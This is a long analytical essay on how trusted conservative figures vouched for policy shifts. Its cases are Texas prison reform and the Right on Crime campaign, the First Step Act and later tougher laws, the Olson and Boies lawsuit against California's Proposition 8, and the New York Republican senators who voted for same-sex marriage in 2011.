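The claim about the prison population also needs care. *Conservatives Must Continue to Lead on Justice Reform*, an article by Brandon, Head and colleagues that Grover Norquist and Marc Levin also signed, said the prison population had fallen by 14 per cent and crime by 29 per cent. The table combines the Justice Center's figures for 2006 and 2008 with later ones from the Legislative Budget Board's *Review of January 2025 Adult Correctional Population Projections* (2025).

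| Year | People in Texas state prisons and jails |
|---|---|
| 2006 | 155,651 |
| 2008 | 156,127 |
| 2018 | 145,474 |
| 2020 | 135,716 |
| 2022 | 119,020 |
| 2024 | 132,412 |
| 2030 (forecast) | 151,454 |

By 2018 the number had fallen by only about 6 per cent. The campaigners may have meant the rate per resident, which would have fallen faster because the state's population was growing. The pandemic caused most of the large drop after 2020.

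Campaigners have changed their claim about crime over time. In 2010 they told reporters that crime in Texas was at its lowest since 1993, according to Right Wing Watch, a liberal monitoring group. The fall shows that Texas could stop its prison population from growing without setting off a crime wave, which was what nervous legislators in other states most needed to know. The reforms may not have caused the fall, since crime was falling across the country in those years.

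### How the signatures worked

The think tank had hired Levin in 2005 as its first crime analyst. Tim Dunn, an oilman who had listened to Colson's radio broadcasts, paid for the post. Levin was the only full-time crime specialist in a national network of conservative state think tanks, so colleagues elsewhere called him about it. After 2007 he and Madden travelled the country describing what Texas had done. Texas had the most executions of any state, so few people could accuse it of being soft on crime.

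Nolan, meanwhile, had spent years holding lunches in Washington with conservatives he knew from his youth in politics. One was Norquist, an anti-tax campaigner who in 1993 had urged Republicans to replace the Cold War with crime as a political issue. Norquist said he changed his mind because he kept hearing the ideas from people he respected, such as David Keene of the American Conservative Union. When Levin decided to turn his work into a formal campaign, Nolan asked these friends to sign its statement of principles.

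Right on Crime launched on 15 December 2010 at Norquist's headquarters, before about 45 members of the media. The signatories included Newt Gingrich and Edwin Meese, Ronald Reagan's former attorney general. A later list also includes William Bennett and Gary Bauer, who had both fought Koop over his advice on condoms. An attendee writing in the ACLU's *The New Politics of Criminal Justice Reform* (2010) noted that Republicans had just won new majorities in 19 state legislatures. Hundreds of newcomers had promised to cut spending.

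Suppose one of those newcomers wants to send fewer drug offenders to prison but expects a rival in the next Republican primary to call him soft on crime. He can now reply that Meese, Reagan's attorney general, agrees with him, and the rival must either drop the charge or make it against Meese as well. Voters don't need to have heard of the statement, because it first has to reassure the legislator and his possible opponents. Nolan said the aim was "total legitimacy" among conservatives.

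Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, added his name in 2011. In a press release carried by Conservative Daily News (2011), Levin said this would increase the movement's credibility nationally. In the 2012 Republican presidential primaries, none of Gingrich's rivals attacked him for changing his position on prisons.

The campaign also worked through the American Legislative Exchange Council, which supplies conservative state legislators with model bills. In the 1990s the council had promoted life sentences for repeat offenders and mandatory minimum sentences, which stop judges from giving shorter terms. Nolan, Madden and an ally on the council's staff persuaded it to promote bills that would reduce prison populations.

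Kentucky, Georgia, Ohio and several other states passed reforms around this time, but it is hard to say how many would have done so without the signatures. Connecticut and Kansas had begun similar work before the campaign began, and Texas had passed a law three years before the launch. Many of the later states also got free expert help from the Pew Charitable Trusts, a large foundation, and its partners. Nobody seems to have measured how many legislators changed their votes because of the signatures.

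### Why the messengers had to be conservatives

Dagan and Teles call what Nolan's friends did "identity vouching", a term they take from the law professor Dan Kahan. In their account, committed partisans ignore even strong evidence that seems to threaten their identity until someone they trust shows them that accepting it would not make them traitors. Moderates can't give that assurance because their own loyalty is in doubt.

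In National Affairs' *Conservatives and Criminal Justice*, Dagan and Teles add that the leading reformers had long conservative records on abortion, guns and taxes, so nobody could plausibly suspect them of working for liberals. Most were not sentencing experts. They chose issues that conservatives would feel strongly about and left the technical work to others.

Some of the money came from the liberal Public Welfare Foundation, which funded both the Texas think tank and Nolan's organisation. Seema Gajwani, who ran its criminal justice programme, said of the grantees' different vocabulary, "That's why we fund them." The grants could have been damaging, since a critic might say that the conservative case had been bought with liberal money. Dagan and Teles answer that the foundations supported work conservatives had already started, and let them choose their arguments and take the credit. The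 funders neither hid nor advertised their grants.

Trusted messengers were not enough on their own. Colson had been saying much the same since the 1980s, and most conservatives had treated his views as eccentric. Dagan and Teles argue that politicians would not listen until crime had fallen, as it did from the early 1990s, because until then reformers were asking Republicans to give up a winning issue. Democrats had also become nearly as tough on crime, which reduced the Republicans' advantage. In the South, Republicans now controlled state governments and had to pay for the prisons themselves.

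Tight budgets mattered less than people often think. Texas acted while it had money to spare, and Norquist called the savings "pennies" next to the cost of pensions and health care. But prisons are a large item in the small budget that a state legislator controls. The need to save money also gave Republicans a respectable reason to discuss a subject many of them cared about on religious or personal grounds.

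The contrast with climate change suggests that a trusted messenger can change a party's position only where no powerful group inside the party has a large stake in keeping it. Police and prosecutors often opposed the criminal justice reforms, but the Republican Party did not depend on them as it depends on energy companies. When environmentalists tried to recruit evangelicals to work on climate change, the main conservative evangelical leaders rejected the idea because it would have split them from those companies.

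### The First Step Act

Congress considered a federal sentencing bill in 2015, but Senator Jeff Sessions helped stop it and the Republican leader, Mitch McConnell, never brought it to a vote. In 2017 Sessions became Donald Trump's attorney general. Reformers nevertheless found an ally in Jared Kushner, Trump's son-in-law, whose father had spent 14 months in federal prison.

The people who built the conservative movement for reform now lobbied the White House. Nolan met Kushner four times, according to The Marshall Project (2017). When someone at one meeting mentioned saving money, Kushner said that was not why they were doing it. Brooke Rollins, the head of the Texas think tank, joined Trump at a round table in January 2018. That May she sat on a White House panel with Kushner, Perry and the Democratic activist Van Jones, according to The Intercept's *Despite Backlash for Working With Trump,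 Activists Say Prison Reform Can’t Wait* (2018).

Reformers began with a bill that did not change sentences. Doug Deason, a donor in the Koch brothers' network, told The Texas Tribune that conservative resistance to changing mandatory minimums was too strong. The House passed this version in May 2018 by 360 votes to 59, according to Euronews (2018), although the ACLU and several leading Democrats opposed it for doing too little. Jones supported it and appeared at the White House, which he said felt like "political suicide".

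Trump's main worry was a repeat of the Willie Horton case. Horton, a murderer, raped a woman while on weekend leave from a Massachusetts prison, and Republicans used the case very effectively against the state's governor, Michael Dukakis, in the 1988 presidential election. CNN (2018) reported that Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas kept reminding Trump of the danger. In August a group of Republican governors told Trump about the benefits of sentencing reform in their own states. This was a clear case of vouching, since the governors had taken the same risk and were still in office. In September, each time Trump mentioned Horton, Jones and the celebrity Kim Kardashian West mentioned Alice Johnson, a grandmother who had been serving life for a non-violent drug offence. Trump had commuted her sentence, and the decision had been widely approved.

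Reformers also bargained for support. They won over the Fraternal Order of Police, a large police union, by excluding people convicted of certain fentanyl offences from early release. Senate Democrats backed the bill after negotiators added shorter mandatory sentences for some crimes and applied an earlier reduction in crack cocaine penalties to about 2,600 people already in prison. Conservative Senator Ted Cruz of Texas agreed once the bill made early release harder for some offenders.

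Trump endorsed the bill on 14 November, but McConnell still would not schedule a vote. Conservatives kept calling his office, with the activist group FreedomWorks organising thousands of the calls, and Trump telephoned him several times. On 11 December, McConnell agreed to schedule a vote. The Senate passed the bill a week later by 87 votes to 12, the House accepted the new version by 358 to 36, and Trump signed it on 21 December.

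The margins were too wide for any single vote to be decisive. The harder task was persuading Trump and McConnell to let the vote happen. Trusted conservatives helped with both, but so did Kushner's family history and Trump's dislike of his attorney general, Sessions. One person familiar with the discussions told CNN that Trump "liked the idea of overruling Sessions". The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the surprising surge of hope for US criminal justice reform* also credits the police endorsements and Sessions's forced resignation that November.

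### Results so far

The First Step Act lets eligible federal prisoners earn credits towards earlier release or home confinement. Between 2020 and January 2024, 44,673 people left prison under the law. The Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, estimates that 9.7 per cent of them were rearrested or returned to prison. Crime and Justice News' *First Step Act Released Inmates Had 55% Lower Recidivism Rate* reports that this was 55 per cent below the rate for people with similar risk scores who were released before the law and tracked for a similar time. That implies a comparison rate of about 22 per cent. The more familiar 45 per cent figure is the wrong comparison because it covers all federal prisoners over three years.

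The estimate avoids the mistake made by supporters of the InnerChange programme in Texas, who compared only its graduates with everyone else. But risk scores can't capture every difference between people, and the pandemic disrupted policing and the courts during part of the later period. It is also unclear whether the law lowered reoffending and, if so, how. GAO's *Federal Prisons*, a January 2026 report by Congress's auditors, notes that eligible prisoners can earn credits without taking part in a programme. A low rearrest rate is therefore reassuring about releasing these people sooner, but it is little evidence of whether the classes work.

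The auditors also found that the Bureau of Prisons generally applied credits towards supervised release but often failed to apply all of them towards home confinement or halfway houses. The Justice Department had not yet published recidivism results because too little time had passed, and its legal duty to report on the law expired in 2025. In May 2026 the department's inspector general identified "several significant issues" in the bureau's use of $1.23 billion meant for the law's programmes, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation (2026).

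### The return of tougher laws

In 2016, Dagan and Teles warned that a rise in violent crime, or Trump's style of politics, could undo the movement. Pacific Standard's *Are Conservatives Really Ready for Comprehensive Criminal Justice Reform?* called the consensus far more fragile than they had suggested. The First Step Act made the warning about Trump look wrong for a while. Murders in the United States then rose by nearly 30 per cent in 2020.

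The clearest reversal was in Louisiana. In 2017 its Republican legislature and Democratic governor had agreed to shorten sentences and expand parole. In February 2024 a new Republican governor, Jeff Landry, called a special session on crime. Legislators abolished parole for almost everyone who committed a crime from that August on and required most of them to serve at least 85 per cent of their sentences.

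National Republicans had also revived the old attack. In 2023 Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, called the First Step Act a "jailbreak bill" while running against Trump for the presidential nomination, though he had voted for the House version as a congressman. Nobody had attacked Gingrich this way in 2012. Trump won the nomination anyway, but his second administration has been tougher on sentencing. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi told federal prosecutors to charge the most serious offense they could readily prove, as Sessions had done. The First Step Act remains in force.

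By March 2025, Texas legislators had proposed at least 121 bills to increase criminal penalties, according to The Texas Tribune's *Texas lawmakers are pushing harsher criminal penalties* (2025). They had created 58 new offences in 2023, more than in any session of the previous decade. The state is also building again. Collier's *Summary of Approved Funding Decisions in SB1 & HB500* (2025) lists $301 million for 14 new dormitories and $190 million to reopen idle prisons. Some of the idle space may be of little use, because the state had closed or idled nearly 14,000 beds when it could not find enough staff, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Sunset Staff Report* (2024).

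Right on Crime has changed too. It used to list reforming offenders and lowering costs to taxpayers among its aims, but now describes its goals as less crime, fewer victims and safer communities. Its agenda for the next Texas legislative session would make prosecutors show grand juries evidence that favours the accused, tighten regulation of bail bondsmen, and act against "rogue prosecutors" who fail to pursue serious crimes. None of these proposals is mainly about sending fewer people to prison.

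### Does vouching last?

These events suggest that vouching works only when few voters are thinking about crime, though not every case fits. A signature from Meese may have protected a legislator then, but not when voters were frightened. Louisiana fits this explanation well, but prosecutors in Texas date the loss of momentum there to about 2015, when crime was still low and five years before murders surged. The First Step Act also fits poorly, since it passed while the president was falsely telling voters that violent crime was out of control.

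Some of the Texas reforms have also outlasted the mood that produced them. The parole board approved 35 per cent of the cases it considered in 2023, compared with 26 per cent in 2006. It sent 4,458 parolees back to prison in 2023, down from 9,875 in 2006, although about as many people were on parole. The budget that pays for new dormitories also maintains treatment programmes for people on probation and adds $25 million for pretrial diversion.

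Parole boards and probation offices can continue these practices without asking a politician to take a public risk, but passing a new bill to shorten sentences requires that risk, and endorsements from 2010 may not reassure a legislator who was not in office then. The Texas prison population is growing again, partly because the courts are working through their pandemic backlog, but the official forecast for 2030 is about 4,000 prisoners below the number Texas held in 2006, when Madden and Whitmire were looking for an alternative to new prisons.

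## Ted Olson and David Boies against Proposition 8

Right on Crime's signatories reassured legislators who were afraid of losing their next primary. Ted Olson and David Boies instead took the case for same-sex marriage to federal judges, who hold office for life and are supposed to ignore a lawyer's politics, so Olson's conservative record had little formal value in court. The Hollywood liberals who hired him wanted that record at least partly for its effect outside the courtroom.

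### The measure

California voters limited marriage to a man and a woman by ordinary statute in 2000. The state's Supreme Court struck that law down in May 2008, and about 18,000 same-sex couples married over the next few months. In November voters overruled the court by passing Proposition 8, which added one sentence to the state constitution: "Only marriage between a man and a woman is valid or recognized in California." It won 52 per cent of the vote, according to the ACLU of Northern California. Gay-rights groups challenged it in the state courts and lost in May 2009, although the existing marriages remained valid. Other same-sex couples could still register as domestic partners, which gave them most of the benefits of marriage under state law but not the name.

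### Recruiting Olson

About ten days after the vote, Chad Griffin had lunch in Beverly Hills with the film director Rob Reiner and his wife, Michele. Griffin was a political consultant who had started out in Bill Clinton's White House press office. An acquaintance stopped at their table and later suggested they call her sister's former husband, Ted Olson. "Why on earth would I want to talk to him?" Michele Reiner asked, according to the Star-Bulletin profile. Her husband was intrigued. Olson had won 44 of his 55 Supreme Court cases, and Reiner thought having such a conservative lawyer would present the issue "in the right kind of light".

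Olson had already turned down an approach about defending Proposition 8. According to The Daily Beast, David Frum, a former speechwriter for George W. Bush, recalled Olson arguing at a dinner in February 2001 that gay people should have every right other Americans had. If Frum remembered correctly, Olson held that view almost eight years before anyone offered him the case.

Griffin set up the American Foundation for Equal Rights to pay for the lawsuit and gave the foundation a logo that suggested the American flag instead of the rainbow. Reiner's wealthy friends contributed $5 million to start it, according to SCOTUSblog's *California's Proposition 8 appeal (Part 2)*. Some gay-rights lawyers worried that this fundraising would draw money away from work on job and housing discrimination, support for HIV patients and foster homes for gay teenagers.

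Olson suggested bringing in Boies, by then a friend, and told the New Yorker writer Margaret Talbot that he wanted to balance his own reputation with that of someone from the other side. The rumour that Olson meant to lose had some logic, because an opponent of same-sex marriage could do great damage by losing a famous case at the Supreme Court. Olson replied in ABA Journal's *Marriage Proposal* that nobody in his 45 years of practice had ever thought he took a case in order to fail, and that a lawyer planning to lose would not have brought in Boies. The second point is stronger, since the plan would have worked only if Boies had joined it or failed to notice it. Talbot (2010) reported in *A Risky Proposal* that by January of that year nobody seemed to be making the charge any more.

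### The argument about timing

The more serious worry was that even sincere lawyers could lose. Nine national gay-rights groups argued in a joint statement, the ACLU's *Why the ballot box and not the courts should be the next step* (2009), that the Supreme Court rarely gets far ahead of public opinion or of the law in most states. When the Court struck down bans on interracial marriage in 1967, only 16 states still had them. In 2009, about 39 states had laws against same-sex marriage, and five allowed it.

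The groups also feared that a defeat would last. In *Bowers v. Hardwick* (1986) the Court had upheld Georgia's law against sodomy, and it took 17 years to reverse itself. Meanwhile gay people lost jobs and custody of their children because others treated the ruling as permission to discriminate. A new defeat could influence state courts, which often follow the Supreme Court's reasoning about equality even when interpreting their own constitutions.

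The groups proposed to repeal Proposition 8 at the ballot box and to begin in federal court with a smaller case. Mary Bonauto, who had won the 2003 ruling that made Massachusetts the first state with same-sex marriage, was already suing over the Defense of Marriage Act (DOMA). Under this 1996 law the federal government refused to recognise same-sex marriages that were valid in the couple's own state. Her organisation, Gay & Lesbian Advocates & Defenders (GLAD), wanted the federal government to go back to accepting each state's decision about who was married, and was not asking any state to change its marriage law.

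Olson and Griffin answered that some couple was bound to sue, perhaps with lawyers who had little experience arguing before the Supreme Court. Olson told Talbot that if somebody was going to bring the case, it should be his team. He also thought California's law was unusually hard to defend because it had created three classes of people: opposite-sex couples who could marry, same-sex couples who already had, and same-sex couples who could not. And he cited Martin Luther King's refusal to tell people suffering discrimination to wait. Pam Karlan, a Stanford law professor, objected on KUNC that King had been talking about a grass-roots movement, not about lawsuits. The distinction matters because a lost lawsuit, unlike a failed march, can set a legal precedent.

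Once it was clear the case would go ahead, three of the groups asked to join it. Griffin refused in a letter, accusing them of working to undermine the case even before he filed it. The ABA Journal noted that Olson and Boies used the groups' warnings as a reason to keep them out. The judge agreed to exclude them but let the city of San Francisco take part.

### The trial

Olson and Boies filed *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* on 22 May 2009 for two couples, Kristin Perry and Sandra Stier, and Paul Katami and Jeffrey Zarrillo. They argued that Proposition 8 violated a fundamental right to marry the person of one's choice and denied gay people equal protection of the laws. Governor Arnold Schwarzenegger declined to defend the measure, and the attorney general, Jerry Brown, conceded that it was unconstitutional. That left the defence to the measure's official sponsors, who hired Charles Cooper, a friend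 of Olson's and his successor in the Reagan Justice Department.

Judge Vaughn Walker wanted evidence, though he could have relied mainly on written arguments. At a hearing in October 2009 he asked Cooper how same-sex marriage would harm opposite-sex marriages, and Cooper eventually said, "I don't know." The answer was awkward but defensible, because under the most lenient constitutional test, called rational basis, a law survives if it has a logical connection to a plausible public purpose, and its defenders do not normally have to prove their case with data. Cooper said the purpose was to steer sexual relationships that could produce children into stable marriages. He warned the court against concluding that everyone who held the traditional view was irrational or bigoted.

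The trial ran from 11 to 27 January 2010. The couples' side called 17 witnesses, nine of them experts, and Cooper's side called two. Only one of Cooper's witnesses, David Blankenhorn, spoke about the state's interest in marriage, and he publicly changed his mind in 2012.

Walker ruled for the couples that August. His findings, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Perry v. Schwarzenegger* (2010), included these:

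- Letting same-sex couples marry would not affect how many opposite-sex couples married or divorced.
- A parent's sex made no difference to how children developed.
- Domestic partnership lacked the social meaning of marriage.

Walker's finding about marriage and divorce relied heavily on testimony that the rates in Massachusetts were no different in the four years after same-sex marriage began than in the four years before. Eight years of data from one state is modest evidence, but Cooper's side had promised to demonstrate some 23 harmful consequences and, in Walker's view, produced no credible evidence of any. He held that Proposition 8 failed even the rational-basis test.

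### What the Supreme Court decided

In 2012 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed that Proposition 8 was unconstitutional, but on narrower grounds. Its main reason was that California had stopped letting same-sex couples call their unions marriages while leaving them the rights that marriage carries. That reasoning would have done little to help couples in states that had never offered them the name or the rights.

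Olson argued for the couples at the Supreme Court on 26 March 2013, and the Court ruled on 26 June. Chief Justice Roberts (2013), in *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, explained that a federal court can hear an appeal only from someone with "standing", which requires a concrete and personal injury. The couples had standing when they sued, because California would not let them marry, but once they had won they no longer had an injury. The state officials who lost chose not to appeal. The measure's sponsors did, but Walker had not ordered them to do anything, so they had no more at stake than any other citizen who wanted the law upheld.

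The Court therefore decided only that a state's refusal to defend a ballot measure does not entitle the measure's private sponsors to defend it on appeal in federal court. It did not decide whether Proposition 8 was constitutional, whether there is a right to marry someone of the same sex, or whether any other state's ban was valid. It also threw out the Ninth Circuit's judgment. That left Walker's order in force, so same-sex couples in California could marry again. Other courts did not have to follow Walker's reasoning, because a trial court's ruling binds only the parties.

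The 5 to 4 vote did not follow the usual ideological lines. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, joined by two conservatives and one liberal. He objected that voters use ballot measures to get around their officials, and that the ruling let those same officials defeat a measure by declining to defend it.

The established groups were right that the Court was not ready to legalise same-sex marriage nationwide. The lasting defeat they feared did not happen, but that does not make their fear unreasonable. If California's officials had appealed, the justices could not have dismissed the appeal for lack of standing and might have ruled against the couples.

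### Windsor and Obergefell

On the same day, the Court decided *United States v. Windsor*, striking down the part of DOMA that Bonauto had attacked. The justices had heard the case of Edith Windsor, a widow, rather than Bonauto's, but it tested the same modest proposition. Windsor's lawyer, Roberta Kaplan, argued it against Paul Clement, according to Congressional Digest's *Before the Court in United States v. Windsor* (2013). Totenberg (2013) reported for NPR that Kennedy seemed more interested at the hearing in the federal government's traditional deference to state marriage laws than in equality. The groups had emphasized that deference in their 2009 statement.

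*Obergefell v. Hodges* brought the national ruling that Olson and Boies had sought. The U.S. Supreme Court (2015) listed five lawyers for the argument on 28 April 2015, and neither man was among them. Bonauto argued that states must let same-sex couples marry, and Donald Verrilli, the Obama administration's solicitor general, supported her.

| Case | Question | Argued for the couples or widow | Argued against | Result |
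|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Hollingsworth v. Perry*, June 2013 | Is Proposition 8 constitutional? | Theodore Olson | Charles Cooper | No answer; Walker's order stands in California |
| *United States v. Windsor*, June 2013 | Can the federal government ignore same-sex marriages that a state recognises? | Roberta Kaplan | Paul Clement | No |
| *Obergefell v. Hodges*, June 2015 | Must states allow same-sex marriages, and recognise those from other states? | Mary Bonauto; Douglas Hallward-Driemeier (on recognition) | John Bursch; Joseph Whalen (on recognition) | Yes to both |

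### The legal contribution

Olson and Boies's clearest legal achievement was to restore same-sex marriage in California, the most populous state. The New Republic called *Perry* a "single failed lawsuit" and put its cost at $6.4 million. But opponents of Proposition 8 had spent about $60 million on the losing campaign against it, so the lawsuit was cheap compared with another ballot campaign. It may not have been quicker, since some activists wanted a repeal vote in November 2012, seven months before the Supreme Court ruled.

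They had less influence on the law elsewhere. Shortly before the Supreme Court ruled on the lawsuit, Paul M. Smith, the lawyer who won the 2003 case that overturned *Bowers*, assessed it in *The Perry Litigation and the Changing Political Landscape for Marriage Equality*. He judged that a conventional legal analysis would find "not very much" effect on other marriage cases. The main state victories, in Massachusetts, Connecticut, California and Iowa, had all come before Walker's decision. Many of the experts at the trial had also been giving evidence for gay-rights groups for years.

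Olson and Boies filed a supporting brief in *Obergefell*. The Daily Beast observed that Kennedy's majority opinion resembled their brief in places and quoted the historian Nancy Cott, who had testified for them in California. Olson said he did not know whether the opinion read like the brief or the brief read like Kennedy's earlier writings, which his team had studied.

### The case for the publicity

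Smith thought the lawsuit's real effect had been on public discussion. California was the largest state, and its voters had taken away a right that couples were already using. The pairing of Olson and Boies was "irresistible to the mainstream press". Griffin's team then drew more attention to the case. When the Supreme Court blocked a plan to broadcast the trial, supporters staged a play based on it, with actors including Brad Pitt and George Clooney. Olson made a conservative case for gay marriage in a *Newsweek* cover essay, which The Advocate (2010) excerpted. He and Boies also briefed executives at large companies.

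Smith argued that all this made same-sex marriage look like a mainstream cause and pushed its opponents towards the margins. He gave Olson and the lawsuit "a lot of the credit" for early movement among Republicans. He also argued that judges notice such changes because they worry about a backlash if they get too far ahead of the public, and he suggested that this change might already have helped the lawsuits against DOMA. If so, Olson and Boies helped the rival strategy succeed.

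Smith had no obvious reason to flatter them. He had co-chaired the board of Lambda Legal, one of the groups that opposed the lawsuit, and was working on two challenges to DOMA himself. But his evidence is less persuasive than his credentials. He cited polls in which support for same-sex marriage rose from 39 per cent in 2008 to 48 per cent in 2012, but acknowledged that decades of other work lay behind the increase. One of his conservative supporters was Dick Cheney, who has a lesbian daughter and already supported same-sex marriage in the summer of 2009, before the trial. A federal judge in Massachusetts ruled for Bonauto's clients against DOMA in July 2010, a month before Walker's decision.

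Reactions in Olson's own circle were mixed. Steven Calabresi, a fellow leader of the Federalist Society, a network of conservative lawyers, predicted that some colleagues would reconsider the argument because Olson was making it. Brian Brown, who ran the National Organization for Marriage, denied that Olson was a conservative. Ed Whelan, the president of a conservative think tank, said Olson had "burned a lot of bridges". By 2013 some of Olson's law partners no longer called him for lunch, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The conservative legal star who is fighting for gay marriage*. He was therefore less able to vouch for the cause than Right on Crime's signatories, who disagreed with their movement about prisons but had not joined a lawsuit against one of its recent victories.

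### The dispute over credit

Jo Becker, the *New York Times* reporter who wrote the 2009 profile of Olson, followed the case from the inside and published *Forcing the Spring* in 2014. She opened the book by writing that a revolution begins with Chad Griffin, whom she compared to Rosa Parks. Evan Wolfson had founded Freedom to Marry and spent decades building support state by state, but she introduced him as a man berating a younger activist. Bonauto does not appear until page 280, according to *Metro Weekly*.

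The conservative gay writer Andrew Sullivan led the attack on Becker's book. In *Jo Becker Responds By Lying About Her Own Book* (2014), he pointed out that *Perry* had affected only California and had not delivered the national breakthrough Griffin promised. He also denied that Griffin had made the movement bipartisan, since gay conservatives, including himself, had been arguing for marriage since the late 1980s. Becker replied that she had written about "a particular group of people at an extraordinary moment", not a complete history. The activist Torie Osborn defended her in HuffPost on the same grounds. In *Jo Becker's "Forcing the Spring"*, the law professor Art Leonard also thought the critics partly unfair, but he blamed Becker and her publisher for a title and publicity that promised the whole story.

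The critics have the stronger case about the legal victory. Kaplan won *Windsor* and Bonauto argued *Obergefell*, and both built on years of work that Becker played down. Sullivan was less reliable about the quarrel in 2009. He wrote that he could not recall the gay-rights community's "full-throated opposition" to the lawsuit, but nine of the community's leading organisations had publicly advised against such a case. He also had a stake in the story, as one of the people Becker left out.

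At least one critic saw some value in the publicity. The New Republic article that called *Perry* a failure also granted that the case had made nationwide marriage "more imaginable" and had encouraged bolder legislation and new lawsuits, a view close to Smith's.

### Evidence that could settle it

To help test Smith's claim, researchers could count how often news stories about same-sex marriage from about 2007 to 2013 quoted a Republican who supported it or treated it as a question of civil rights, especially in outlets with conservative readers. If Olson and Boies made the difference, both figures should have jumped after May 2009 or during the trial, and stayed high. A steady rise from earlier years, or jumps after victories in the states, would favour Sullivan. The best evidence on public opinion would come from surveys that questioned the same Republicans before and after the trial and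 asked whether they had heard of Olson's part in it.

Participants and journalists offered much looser evidence. Griffin's public relations firm said the case had produced thousands of articles and helped to move the polls, but it was advertising its own work. In August 2010 The Advocate wrote that the press had begun to treat marriage as a moral test for politicians and not just an election issue. Its example was an MSNBC interview the morning after Walker's ruling, in which the hosts pressed an adviser to Barack Obama about the president's opposition to same-sex marriage. If the change was real, it came from the ruling, which less famous lawyers might also have won.

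In 2009, before the trial, the Columbia law professor Nathaniel Persily predicted that a majority of Americans would favour same-sex marriage "within five years, if not sooner". He based this on a steep rise in support since 2004, and he thought a Supreme Court victory for Olson and Boies might slow that rise. Several polls showed a majority by 2012. The publicity from *Perry* may have brought that majority forward by a year or two, but Persily had expected one without the case.

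## Republican officeholders who came to support same-sex marriage

While the lawsuit over Proposition 8 was still on appeal, New York legalised same-sex marriage through legislation. On 24 June 2011 the state Senate, which Republicans controlled, passed the Marriage Equality Act by 33 votes to 29. Four Republicans voted for it: James Alesi, Mark Grisanti, Roy McDonald and Stephen Saland. Unlike Olson, who could only try to influence other people's decisions, they could vote on the law themselves.

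### How many of the four were pivotal

The bill needed 32 votes in the 62-member Senate. Of the 30 Democrats, 29 supported it, so it needed three Republicans, and it got four. No single Republican's vote was decisive, because the bill would still have passed by 32 votes to 30 if one of the four had voted no. If two had voted no, it would have failed.

Saland usually gets credit for the deciding vote because of the order in which the senators declared their support. Alesi and McDonald had brought the total to 31 in mid-June. According to Metro Weekly's *A Singular Sensation*, Saland became the 32nd when he announced his support on the night of the vote, and Grisanti followed later in the debate.

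A fairer measure is the chance, before anyone knew the result, that a senator's vote would decide it. Suppose each of the other three was equally likely to vote yes or no. The fourth senator's vote is decisive if exactly two of them vote yes, which happens in three of the eight possible combinations, or 37.5 per cent of the time. A voter in a state referendum has far less influence, which is why campaigners were willing to spend so much effort on so few people.

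Democrats supplied five of the bill's nine new votes in 2011, and Republicans supplied four. In December 2009 the Senate had rejected a similar bill by 38 votes to 24, with every Republican against it. Solomon (2011), the campaign director of Freedom to Marry, wrote that donors had spent $800,000 in the 2010 elections against senators of both parties who had voted no, and that three of those senators had lost their seats. Other Democrats changed their minds.

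The bill also could not reach the floor without permission from the Republican leader, Dean Skelos. He opposed it but allowed a vote, just as Mitch McConnell eventually allowed one on the First Step Act.

### The religious exemptions

Saland negotiated the bill's religious exemptions with the governor, Andrew Cuomo, a Democrat. As passed, the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the domestic relations law* (2011) allowed religious organisations, charities they controlled and their employees to refuse services or premises for a wedding. Nobody could sue them for refusing, and no state or local authority could penalise them. Religious groups also kept their existing right to favour their own members in jobs and housing.

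Wexelblat (2012), in *Trojan Horse or Much Ado about Nothing*, notes that the exemptions gave nothing to businesses without a religious affiliation. A church could turn away a wedding reception, but an ordinary hotel had no new right to do so.

One clause provided that if a court struck down any part of the act, the whole act would fall. Margaret O'Brien Steinfels, a former editor of the Catholic magazine Commonweal, pointed to a *New York Times* report that explained why the clause mattered to Republicans. Anyone who challenged the exemptions in court would put same-sex marriage itself at risk.

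Gay City News' *Pro-Equality GOP Senator Saland Ekes Out Primary Win; McDonald an Apparent Loser* credits these talks with winning both Saland and Grisanti. Grisanti gave a tactical reason as well as a moral one. He thought that if this bill failed, a later one would pass without such strong exemptions. A legislator who expects to lose eventually can get better terms by settling early. But the exemptions did not win over the rest of the party. They passed 36 to 26, with 25 of the 32 Republicans voting against them. Skelos and two others voted for the exemptions and then against the bill.

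### The donors' promise

Weeks before the vote, two of Cuomo's advisers met a group of rich Republican donors in Manhattan. The *New York Times* account, quoted in The New Republic's *The Gay Marriage Vote And The Power Of Money*, names the hedge fund managers Cliff Asness, Dan Loeb and Paul Singer, who has a gay son. Cuomo could secure the Democratic votes and wanted the donors to help win Republican ones. *Wealthy New York Republicans Back Marriage Equality Push* (Burroway, 2011) reports that rich Republicans had given about two-thirds of the money raised for the campaign by mid-May, and that Singer alone had given $425,000.

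They also offered to protect senators who switched. Donors invited Alesi to a meeting on Park Avenue and said they would eagerly support him if he backed the bill. Steinfels asked whether this amounted to buying his vote. The question is reasonable, but Alesi was already likely to switch. He had voted no in 2009 with his head in his hands and later admitted he had struggled with the decision. The promise probably made it safer for him to do what he already wanted.

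The donors kept their word. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Money flows to GOP backers of same-sex marriage in New York* reported that McDonald raised $448,732 in the six months after the vote, about 27 times as much as in the same months of 2009. Saland raised $425,000 and Grisanti $325,000, and Alesi expected to report at least $350,000. Olson was among the contributors. Singer, Loeb and another financier also gave $350,000 to the Senate Republicans' campaign committee in recognition of the senators' decision to allow the vote.

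### What happened to the four

New York's Conservative Party, a small party that usually endorses Republicans and lists them on its own ballot line, withdrew its support from all four. The National Organization for Marriage promised to remove them from office.

| Senator | Republican primary, September 2012 | Later result | Who took the seat |
|---|---|---|---|
| James Alesi | Did not run | Retired in 2012 | A Democrat |
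| Roy McDonald | Lost by 99 votes | Stopped campaigning | Kathleen Marchione, the Republican who beat him |
| Stephen Saland | Won by 107 votes | Lost in November 2012 by 2,096 votes | A Democrat |
| Mark Grisanti | Won by 20 points | Re-elected in 2012; lost the 2014 primary and general election | A Democrat |

The Advocate noted that until McDonald's defeat, campaigners could say that no Republican had lost a seat over such a vote. McDonald had raised about $900,000 to Marchione's $175,000, but only registered Republicans could vote in the primary, which excluded many of the people who admired him most. Dimopoulos, in *Marriage vote echoes in Senate primary*, describes other handicaps. Redistricting had given McDonald many voters who did not know him, and he had supported a tax on high incomes. He had also told reporters that people who disliked his politics could "take the job and shove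 it", and at least one local party official cited that remark as a reason for opposing him. He lost by 99 votes, so any of these handicaps could have caused his defeat.

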